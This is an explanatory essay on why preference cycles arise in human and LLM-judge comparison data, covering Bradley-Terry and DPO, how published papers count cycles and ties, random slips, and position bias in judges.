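# What Causes Preference Cycles in Human and AI Feedback Data

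## What a preference cycle is and why a reward score cannot represent one

Developers train chat assistants and other AI systems partly on comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Each such judgment is called a preference pair, and a training run may use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The standard methods use these pairs to give each response a single score for how good it is. This assumes that the judgments fit together into a ranking, but sometimes response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is a preference cycle, and no assignment of scores can reproduce it. Cycles have several different causes, from a judge's momentary carelessness to real disagreement between people, and what a developer should do about a cycle depends on its cause.

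### Where preference pairs come from

In the oldest method of collecting preference data, a paid labeler talks to a model and chooses between two candidate replies at each turn. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes the usual rating scales, which include a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a tie option. Before training, developers commonly reduce ratings on either scale to a record of which reply the labeler preferred.

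A recent large example is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains just over 40,000 comparisons, each between responses from two different models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. For each pair, the team averaged the three judgments that agreed most, but discarded the pair if even those three were far apart.

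Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers instead ask a language model, called an LLM judge, which of two responses is better. A related method asks the model for grades. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Grades can be turned into preference pairs by, for example, pairing the top-graded response with a randomly chosen lower-graded one. Lambert notes that it is not publicly known how much of the feedback behind the newest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

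### From pairs to scores

The pairs then train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and gives out one number. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made its reward model by taking a language model, removing the final layer, which normally produces words, and training the rest to produce a score. For each pair, training widens the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. In symbols, it minimises

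−log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train the language model on the pairs directly, with the same loss, if one puts the following quantity in the place of the score:

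β log( π(response) / π_ref(response) ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant that controls how far the two can diverge. A response therefore scores high when training has made it more likely. This is still one number per response, so DPO cannot represent anything that a single score cannot.

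Both methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into chances of winning:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so equal scores give even chances. The log-odds that A beats B, meaning the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are exactly r(A) − r(B). If A beats B two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1, so A's score must exceed B's by log 2, about 0.69.

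The formula also gives a win rate for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three. Then A's score is 2 log 2 higher than C's, which means the odds are 4 to 1 and A should beat C four times in five.

### A cycle in three short answers

Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and three responses:

- A: "Seven minutes."
- B: "Seven minutes, for a soft yolk."
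- C: "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one."

A judge who likes short answers might think that one extra detail isn't worth the extra words, but that two are. Suppose response B has one more detail than A, and C has one more than B. The judge picks A over B and B over C, but picks C over A because C has two more details. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they form a cyclic triad, a set of three responses in which the judgments on all three pairs run in a circle.

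This judge's preferences are not transitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain that a person, group or society with transitive preferences that prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. They add that any theory that assigns numbers to options has to assume transitivity, because numbers are ordered. If r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C), so no set of scores for the egg answers can also place C above A.

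*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined four model match-ups with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and found non-transitive preferences in all of them.

### Why the differences must sum to zero

The Bradley-Terry model makes the conflict exact. Go once around the loop and add up the score differences:

( r(A) − r(B) ) + ( r(B) − r(C) ) + ( r(C) − r(A) ) = 0.

The score differences around the loop, A minus B, B minus C and C minus A, always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Suppose that, over many judgments, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Each of these rates requires a score difference of log 2, so the three differences would have to add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this case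 and calls the total around the loop the cycle sum. When the cycle sum is not zero, no scores can reproduce all three rates, so a larger reward model or more data does not help. The paper also proves that, for rewards within mild bounds, cycle sums set a minimum on the model's error in fitting the data, and that the same kind of result holds for DPO.

A nonzero cycle sum does not always mean that the preferences form a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows how one can occur without a cycle. Each pair of responses has a margin, which is positive if the response named first wins. Any set of margins splits, in exactly one way, into a part that scores could have produced and a part that runs around loops. In the paper's example, the score part has A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 2. The loop part has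 A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and C ahead of A by 1. Adding the two parts puts A ahead of B by 2, B ahead of C by 2, and A ahead of C by 1. These margins rank A first, B second and C third, but scores could not have produced them, because A would then have to lead C by 4.

If those margins are log-odds, A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. Given the first two, the Bradley-Terry model would predict 98% for the third, so it fits badly even though the order is transitive. A preference cycle appears only when the loop part weighs more than twice as much as the score part, because the third margin then changes sign. A poor Bradley-Terry fit is therefore not, by itself, evidence of cycles.

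### Exactly when a reward model is possible

A reward model cannot represent a cycle even if we drop the Bradley-Terry formula and require less of the scores. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as capturing a set of preferences if, whenever more than half of the judgments favour one response over another, the favoured response has the higher score, by any amount. The paper proves that, provided no pair is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

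A reward score can represent preferences over a finite set of responses exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. Scores come in an order, so they cannot represent a cycle. If there is no cycle, some response loses to no other. Otherwise, we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and with finitely many responses we would eventually return to an earlier one, which would make a cycle. The response that loses to no other gets the highest score, and repeating this step with the remaining responses gives each of them a lower score in turn.

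Liu and colleagues also prove that checking triads is enough, because any longer cycle contains one of length three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triad, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

The theorem is only about whether a score can get every majority right, and a score that fails can still get some right. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three form a cycle and the fourth narrowly beats each of them. A score can correctly put the fourth response on top, but it must be wrong about at least one pair among the other three. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a paper on training with cyclic preferences, calls the standard pipeline "fundamentally unequipped" to handle intransitive preferences and says that under them every option loses to another. The second claim is true of three responses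 in a cycle but, as the example shows, not of every larger set.

### Single answers, averages and pools

People use the word "cycle" for findings that come from quite different data, and the differences matter for what a cycle proves.

The egg judge answered each question once. A cycle in one judge's single answers is the easiest kind to observe, but it is also the weakest evidence of a real preference cycle. The Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities, so it allows for such a cycle to occur by chance. A judge with a consistent ranking can produce one by slipping on one of three close comparisons, and the cycle may disappear if the judge answers the same questions again.

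When the same judge answers the same questions many times, slips tend to cancel out in the averages, so a cycle there is harder to dismiss as error. But the judge may still have been consistent on every occasion. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places three times a week. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and she always picks the nearer meeting place. On any given day she has a strict ranking by distance, and the cycle appears only when the days are added together.

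Language models may be similar. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly gave seven open-weight models the same comparisons, varying the wording and the order of the options. In one task, the model had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. On average, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. They propose that a model's answers behave as if they came from a mixture of several internally consistent orderings, with one of them applying each time.

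Finally, a cycle can appear in the majority preferences of many judges whose answers are pooled. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even when every judge has a consistent ranking. Liu and colleagues assume that each labeler has such a ranking, but the theorem uses only the win rates, so it also applies to one judge's averages. Reward models ordinarily learn from pooled data, and the standard loss has terms for the winner and the loser but none for who judged them. If each option in the cycle beats the next two times in three, the scores fail in the same way whether the data came from one judge whose answers vary or from three consistent judges who disagree.

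### Why many datasets cannot show a cycle

A cyclic triad needs three responses to one prompt and a separate judgment on each of the three pairs. Much of the data described above lacks these. Wang and colleagues collected two responses per prompt, so their 40,000 comparisons contain no triads. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs. Pairs from a single ranking cannot form a cycle, though pairs combined from several labelers' rankings of the same responses could. Pairs also cannot form a cycle if they are derived from one overall grade per response, such as the average of the four grades in Cui and colleagues' data.

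Part of the reason is that the number of judgments needed to compare every pair grows quadratically, from six for four responses to 45 for ten. *HelpSteer* (2023), an early dataset in the NVIDIA series, gave this growth as a reason to have annotators rate each response on its own instead. Even three responses may not be enough to test for a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, points out that if B has beaten both A and C, the comparison between A and C has no bearing on transitivity. In a cycle of three, each response wins exactly once, and B has already won twice.

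Finding no cycles in such data is therefore very weak evidence that the judges' preferences aren't circular. Suppose the egg judge compares a terse answer with a slightly fuller one on a question about eggs, a slightly fuller answer with one of the fullest kind on a question about rice, and one of the fullest kind with a terse one on a question about pasta. The judge's preferences among the three kinds of answer are still circular, but no single prompt contains a cycle, and a score that can vary by prompt can fit all three verdicts perfectly.

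## How cycles are counted and how common they are

Published rates of preference cycles among LLM judges range from under 1% to 68%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted, though the judges also differ. A rate can be a share of triads, larger sets of responses or single responses, and it can include or ignore ties. There are few figures for human raters.

### Cyclic triads

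The simplest measure is the share of triads that are cyclic. The three comparisons in a triad can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. A judge who flipped a coin for every comparison would therefore make 25% of triads cyclic on average. Even a rate of 12% is about half of what this random judge would produce.

A judge who ranks A above B above C can still produce a cycle by slipping. The flip rate, e, is the probability that a single judgment goes against the judge's underlying ranking. A cycle appears if the judge slips only on A against C, with probability e(1 − e)², or on both of the other pairs but not that one, with probability e²(1 − e). These add up to e(1 − e), so a flip rate of 2% makes 1.96% of triads cyclic. As long as slips are rare and equally likely on every pair, the share of cyclic triads nearly equals the flip rate.

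*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests a model called JEV on political science replications. JEV compared 80 responses in every possible pair, and 639 of the resulting 82,160 triads (0.8%) were cyclic. The paper also reports Kendall's coefficient of consistence, which is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triads to the largest number possible. For 80 responses that maximum is 21,320, so JEV scores 0.97. Random choices would score close to 0.

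### Sets that contain a cycle

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, instead count the sets of responses that contain a cycle. The judge compares all six pairs among four responses to a prompt, and the Cycle Incidence Rate is the share of prompts with at least one cycle. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one good response and three rejected ones per prompt, the rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

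The chance baseline is much higher with four responses. If a coin flip decides each of the six pairs, there are 64 possible outcomes. Of these, 24 are free of cycles, one for each way to rank the four responses. The other 40, or 62.5%, contain a cycle.

A judge with a 2% flip rate also looks worse on this measure than on triads, of which 2% are cyclic. Suppose the judge's ranking is A, B, C, D. Flipping two neighbours, such as A and B, leaves a consistent ranking, but flipping A and C, B and D, or A and D creates a cycle. Three of the six possible flips create a cycle, so the rate is roughly three times the flip rate, and the exact figure is 5.8%.

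We can also convert in the other direction, from the Cycle Incidence Rate to the share of cyclic triads, without assuming anything about slips. If there are no ties and a set of four contains a cycle, one or two of its four triads are cyclic. The share of cyclic triads is therefore between a quarter and a half of the Cycle Incidence Rate. That is between 1.3% and 2.5% of triads for GPT-5.2, and between about 2% and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These ranges are approximate because about 8% of the comparisons in this data were ties.

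Larger sets of items widen the gap between the share of triads that are cyclic and the share of sets that contain a cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, one judge produced at least one cycle on 67% of documents. Gupta and Kumar conclude that a low average hides serious inconsistency on particular documents.

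Part of this gap arises because eight summaries make 56 triads, so a judge with the same 2% flip rate on every pair would produce at least one cycle in 34% of documents. The worst case is better evidence, because Mistral-Small made 17 of the 56 triads cyclic on one document, while choosing at random would average 14.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues simulated sets of eight to twelve responses with a 10% flip rate, and about 95% of the sets contained a cycle. A cycle rate means little without the number of responses per set, so they fix their set size at four.

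### Ties

In a strict cycle, every comparison has a winner. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses a broader count. Its judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared responses from three models to each of about 800 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each response and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

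Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes. Thirteen fit a ranking that allows ties, and the other fourteen are non-transitive. Only two of the fourteen are strict cycles, and the rest are cases such as "A ties B, B ties C, A beats C". In the paper, 4.0% to 8.5% of cases were non-transitive for GPT-4-Turbo, depending on which models it compared, and 20.9% to 22.9% were for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If wins, losses and ties were equally likely, the chance baseline would be 52%, not 25%.

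An appendix repeats the count without the tie band, which leaves only strict cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's rate falls to between 0.25% and 2.9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's to between 0.25% and 2.0%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, no longer looks worse, because its averaged probabilities had clustered near 50% and the broader count mostly measured indecision. The paper defends the tie band on the ground that ties indicate a judge's uncertainty. That is reasonable, but a judge can be uncertain without having cyclic preferences. For example, a reward model that scores A slightly above B and B slightly above C can produce "A ties B, B ties C, A beats C" even though it gets every winner right.

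Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count a set of four or five responses as non-transitive if any three of them break transitivity, including through ties. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of sets were non-transitive. Most of the violations they found came from ties, and the rate fell to 4.4% when they used the judge's probabilities to settle the verdicts.

### Strongly connected components

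Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure, 68%, in *ELSPR*, a paper on filtering training data for LLM judges. They draw an arrow between each pair of responses to show which one won, or arrows both ways if the verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Then they look for strongly connected components, which are groups where one can follow arrows from any response to any other. Their figure is the share of all responses that are in components with at least three members, excluding components where every pair is tied.

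In the earlier example, "A ties B, B ties C, A beats C", arrows run both ways between A and B and between B and C. There is therefore a path from A to C and back through B, whichever way the arrow between A and C points. All three responses count as non-transitive, although there is no strict cycle.

The effect grows with more responses. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses correctly, except that it cannot tell neighbours apart, so its verdict on each pair of neighbours depends on the order of presentation. These verdicts contain no strict cycles, and the Cycle Incidence Rate would be zero for any four of the responses. If ties count, 5 of the 35 triads (14%) are non-transitive. On the measure in *TrustJudge*, 16 of the 35 sets of four (46%) are non-transitive. On the measure in *ELSPR*, the rate is 100% because all seven responses lie in one strongly connected component.

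Yu and colleagues tested their judges on seven responses per question from five parts of AlpacaEval. Qwen2.5-Max's results ranged from 64% to 75%, with an average of 68%. That average could occur with many strict cycles or with none.

The table below shows the scores of two imaginary judges who never declare ties. One has a consistent ranking but a 2% flip rate on every pair, and the other decides every pair by coin toss.

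| Measure | 2% flip rate | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triads | 2.0% | 25% |
| Sets of four with a cycle | 5.8% | 62.5% |
| Sets of eight with a cycle | 34% | over 99.9% |
| Responses in a strongly connected component, seven per question | 17% | 96% |

Ties can lower one of these measures and raise another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B several versions of the judging instructions. Two listed the same criteria, but one told the judge to find a winner whenever possible and the other told it to declare a tie if in any doubt. The Cycle Incidence Rate was 5.7% with the decisive version and 2.3% with the cautious one, because a tied pair adds no arrow and so cannot be part of a cycle. With the cautious version, the judge also picked the correct response less often, 77% of the time against 82%. In *ELSPR*, by contrast, allowing Qwen2.5-Max to declare ties raised its average from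 68% to about 77%.

### Soft measures

A yes-or-no count of cycles treats slight and large contradictions the same. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* therefore adds a measure called Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation. For each pair in a triad, it uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict the win rate from the win rates of the other two pairs. It then compares the predicted and observed rates using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and averages the divergences over the three pairs.

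The paper gives an example of such a gap between whole models, using win rates averaged over all instructions. GPT-4-Turbo as judge gave its own responses a 50% win rate against GPT-4o's, and gave GPT-4o's a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus's. The predicted win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus is therefore 68%, but the observed rate was 72%. These three models don't form a cycle, and the researchers found no strict cycles in the averaged win rates of 20 models, although individual instructions had produced some.

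The soft score was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.26 to 0.27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Soft scores can be used to rank judges, but they are not percentages, so they cannot be compared with the other rates.

Soft violations are usually far more common than cycles. *JEV versus LLMs* checked 11,841 ordered triples for two conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. The weak condition held in 98% of triples and the strong one in 80%.

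### The rates side by side

| Judge | Data | Measure | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | Non-transitive triads, with ties | 4.0–8.5% | *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | Strictly cyclic triads | 0.25–2.9% | same |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | Non-transitive triads, with ties | 20.9–22.9% | same |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | Strictly cyclic triads | 0.25–2.0% | same |
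| GPT-4o | LFQA-HP-1M | Cyclic triads | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4-Scout | LFQA-HP-1M | Cyclic triads | 12.2% | same |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | LFQA-HP-1M | Cyclic triads | 15.3% | same |
| Four judges | Summaries, for coherence | Cyclic triads | 0.8–4.1% | Gupta and Kumar |
| Four judges | Summaries, for coherence | Sets of eight with a cycle | 33–50% | same |
| JEV | Political science replication | Cyclic triads | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |
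| GPT-5.2 | RewardBench 2 | Sets of four with a cycle | 5.0% | Liu, Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RewardBench 2 | Sets of four with a cycle | 8.2% | same |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench and ArenaHard | Non-transitive sets of four or five, with ties | 15.2% | Wang, Song and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Max | AlpacaEval | Responses in a strongly connected component | 68% | Yu and colleagues |

The rates for cyclic triads alone still run from 0.25% to about 15%, so the rate also depends on the judge and the task. The clearest comparison is between the three judges tested on LFQA-HP-1M, which answered under the same conditions. All three agreed with the human labels between 68% and 70% of the time, but Gemini-2.5-flash had more than three times GPT-4o's rate of cycles, so agreement with humans is a poor guide to consistency.

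The exact values of these three rates are less certain than their order. *LFQA-HP-1M* classes a triad as "not testable" when the response shared by the first two comparisons wins both. If its rates exclude these triads, they are up to 1.5 times what they would be over all triads, and the chance baseline is 33%.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier counts and concludes that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and gets worse with weaker judges. The first two points fit the table well. I put less weight on the third, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's much higher rate depends on counting ties.

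### Human raters

*LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human preference pairs but reports cycle rates only for its three LLM judges. The largest source of these pairs, SHP-2, takes comments from sites such as Reddit and treats one as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Pairs from SHP-2 cannot form a cycle because the preferred comment always has the higher score.

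Other papers mention or construct cycles without measuring how common they are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data, calls human preferences "often intransitive" and cites earlier research for the claim. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs cycles from the UltraFeedback grades to test a training method. It selects three responses that each beat another on a different dimension, such as honesty or helpfulness. Because these cycles were constructed, they don't show how often raters produce cycles.

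Disagreement between raters gives a rough estimate of the share of cyclic triads. Suppose everyone shares one underlying ranking and has the same probability e of flipping any pair. Two raters then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the share of cyclic triads. Yu and colleagues cite agreement between human annotators as low as 65.7%. At that rate, about 17% of triads would be cyclic if each pair got a single vote. The true figure is probably lower, since people slip mostly on close pairs, where a slip often swaps two neighbours in the ranking without creating a cycle. Some disagreement also comes from differences in taste, which the formula ignores. Because the estimate rests on such strong assumptions, it is no substitute for counting cycles in real human judgments.

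### What a dataset needs

To count cycles in a way that others can interpret, researchers need data with the following features:

- Each prompt has at least three responses, and a rater has judged every pair separately.
- Each judgment carries an identifier for the rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes what analysts typically get as a prompt, candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. With only that, nobody can tell one rater's cycle from a cycle that appears when several raters' judgments are pooled.
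- The data records which response came first, and ideally includes a verdict in each order.
- Ties remain in the data as ties, along with the rule that defined them, so that others can count strict cycles separately.
- Some raters judge the same pairs more than once, which shows whether a cycle returns.
- There are enough complete triads to measure a small rate. GPT-4-Turbo's lowest strict rate, 0.25%, amounts to two instructions out of about 800.

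## How near-equal responses and presentation order cause cycles

A judge with a consistent ranking can still produce a cycle by making random errors on close comparisons or by favouring whichever response comes first. Both causes mainly affect comparisons between responses of similar quality. Random error is the simpler explanation, and it is the baseline for judging any other.

### Random slips

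As the previous section showed, a judge who flips every pair with the same probability e makes e(1 − e) of triads cyclic, which is half the rate at which two such judges disagree. The 65.7% agreement between human annotators that Yu and colleagues cite would by itself predict about 17%. A more general formula lets the flip rate differ between pairs. Suppose the judge ranks A above B above C, and slips with probability x on A against B, y on B against C, and z on A against C. If slips are independent, the share of cyclic triads is

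z(1 − x)(1 − y) + xy(1 − z),

which reduces to e(1 − e) when all three flip rates equal e.

The 17% prediction assumes that the three pairs in a triad are equally hard, but A against C is usually the easiest. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A then beats C 98.8% of the time, and the formula gives 2% cyclic triads. With a 10% flip rate on every pair, 9% of triads would be cyclic. Accounting for the easier pair changes the prediction less when judges disagree a lot. If the three responses are evenly spaced and agreement averages 65.7% over the three pairs, the prediction falls from 17% to about 13.5%.

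Differences between prompts distort the estimate less. Even if some prompts are harder than others, the share of cyclic triads is still half the average disagreement, as long as the three pairs within each prompt have the same flip rate.

Whether errors are independent across comparisons matters more, because an error has to change from one comparison to the next to produce a cycle. Suppose an annotator skims response B once, misses its best sentence, and underrates it in every comparison. B does worse against both A and C, but the verdicts still form a ranking, with B too low. Liu, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish random fluctuations, which produce cycles, from steady biases, such as always preferring the longer answer, which don't. They treat most cycles as random error, but acknowledge that real judges err more on some queries and comparisons than on others, and that some cycles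 may be genuine.

### People who judge the same thing twice

The most direct way to measure human error is to ask people the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past queries, only one of which was written with access to that information. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

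They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". This is consistent with people making more errors on close pairs, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample.

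If we treat every mismatch as a random slip, 68% agreement implies a flip rate of 20% and 16% cyclic triads. But participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be preferences that became ties. Ties made up 18% of judgments in the main study. If they were equally common in the retest, only about 17% of the decisive repeat answers were reversals, and the predicted share of cyclic triads drops to about 9%. People may also have changed their minds over the three days. These predictions can't be tested on the study's data, which has only two responses per query.

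Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't reflect a stable preference. They found pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

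The items were similar rather than identical, so these figures are not error rates. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the other three, the prompts differed only in wording, but 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

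The PRISM data also contains 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same exchange more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and one annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases show how large an inconsistency can be but not how often one occurs.

Someone whose impression of a response moves by 30 points will often reverse a comparison between two responses that are closer than that, so these ratings are relevant even though single ratings cannot form a cycle. The errors may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale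 itself, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### Closely matched models

If slips cause cycles, cycles should be more common among responses of similar quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this with four groups of three models. The researchers chose some groups with large gaps between the models' win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and others with small gaps. For each of 805 instructions, the judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four results.

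These are the rates with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Models and their leaderboard win rates | Gaps | Non-transitive, with near-ties | Strict cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | Both large | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Yi-34B (30%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% |
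| Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4 (22%) | Both small | 8.5% | 2.9% |

Strict cycles rise from 2 instructions in the first group to 23 in the last. Each row covers only one group of models, but the researchers also examined every group of three from 20 models, and non-transitivity again peaked where both gaps were near zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. The paper suggests that the gaps had little effect because it could not tell good answers from bad ones.

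According to the formula for random slips, cycles become likely only when at least two of the three pairs are close. If only A and B are close, a slip swaps them and leaves a consistent ranking. The groups with only one small gap still have some cycles, perhaps because models that are far apart on average can give equally good answers to a particular instruction.

A judge who trades off several qualities would also produce cycles mostly among near-equal responses, even without random error. As the margins in the first section showed, a real cycle appears only when the loop part of a judge's preferences is more than twice as large as the score part. When one response is much better than another, the score part is too large for that. The paper suggests that GPT-4-Turbo may weigh close answers in a way that resembles rock-paper-scissors.

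Even fluctuating impressions can create a cycle that doesn't average out. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied judges that give each response a probability distribution over scores, and they note that asking which response is more likely to score higher can give intransitive results. Suppose a judge scores from 1 to 9, and each response has three equally likely scores:

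- A: 2, 4 or 9
- B: 1, 6 or 8
- C: 3, 5 or 7

Responses A, B and C can form a cycle even if each has an average score of 5. If the judge draws a fresh score for each response in every comparison, A can beat B five times in nine, B can beat C five times in nine, and C can beat A five times in nine. Repeating the comparisons would only confirm the cycle, but comparing the average scores would give a three-way tie.

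### How presentation order creates a cycle

Position bias can cause cycles even when the judge's choices aren't random. Suppose A is one point better than B, B is one point better than C, and the judge adds three points to whichever response comes first. The largest real gap is two points, so the first response always wins. If the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle.

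A preference for whichever response comes first can cause cycles because the same response may come first in one comparison and second in another. A preference for long answers doesn't cause cycles this way, because an answer's length stays the same in every comparison.

If a judge always picks the response shown first, the order within each pair determines whether a cycle appears. When the judge sees every pair in alphabetical order, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. This looks like a perfect ranking, but reversing the order would put C on top. Finding no cycles is therefore no evidence against position bias unless the order varied. If a coin flip sets the order of each pair, every verdict is random, and 25% of triads are cyclic on average.

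Cycles can occur even when the bonus is too small to decide every pair. If it is 1.5 points, A always beats C, but the order still decides A against B and B against C. With random orders, B beats A and C beats B in 25% of triads, and those triads are cyclic. If only one pair is close enough for the order to change the result, there are no cycles.

Position bias remains common in recent judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges tended to favour the first response, though the size of the effect varied between languages and criteria.

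People may have a similar bias. The human annotators in the same study preferred the first response in 58% to 64% of decisive judgments on every criterion except safety. But this could also be because the better response came first more often.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) concludes that position bias depends on the judge model. The first response won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's votes on 21 of 29 questions, and the majority of GPT-4.1-mini's on 17. However, 29 questions are too few to establish a difference between these two models.

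*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) measured order effects in 20 models that chose which of two tasks to do and then did it. It estimates that, between two Quora questions they liked equally, Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first about 94% of the time and DeepSeek V3 would choose the second about 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two Quora questions (84%) but the first of two workplace tasks (76%), so the direction of the effect can change with the task. These models were choosing work for themselves, not judging responses, but the results suggest that a correction for order measured on one kind of data may fail on another.

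### Judging both orders

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the average is 65%, and A wins. The advantage of coming first helps A in one order and B in the other, so it largely cancels out.

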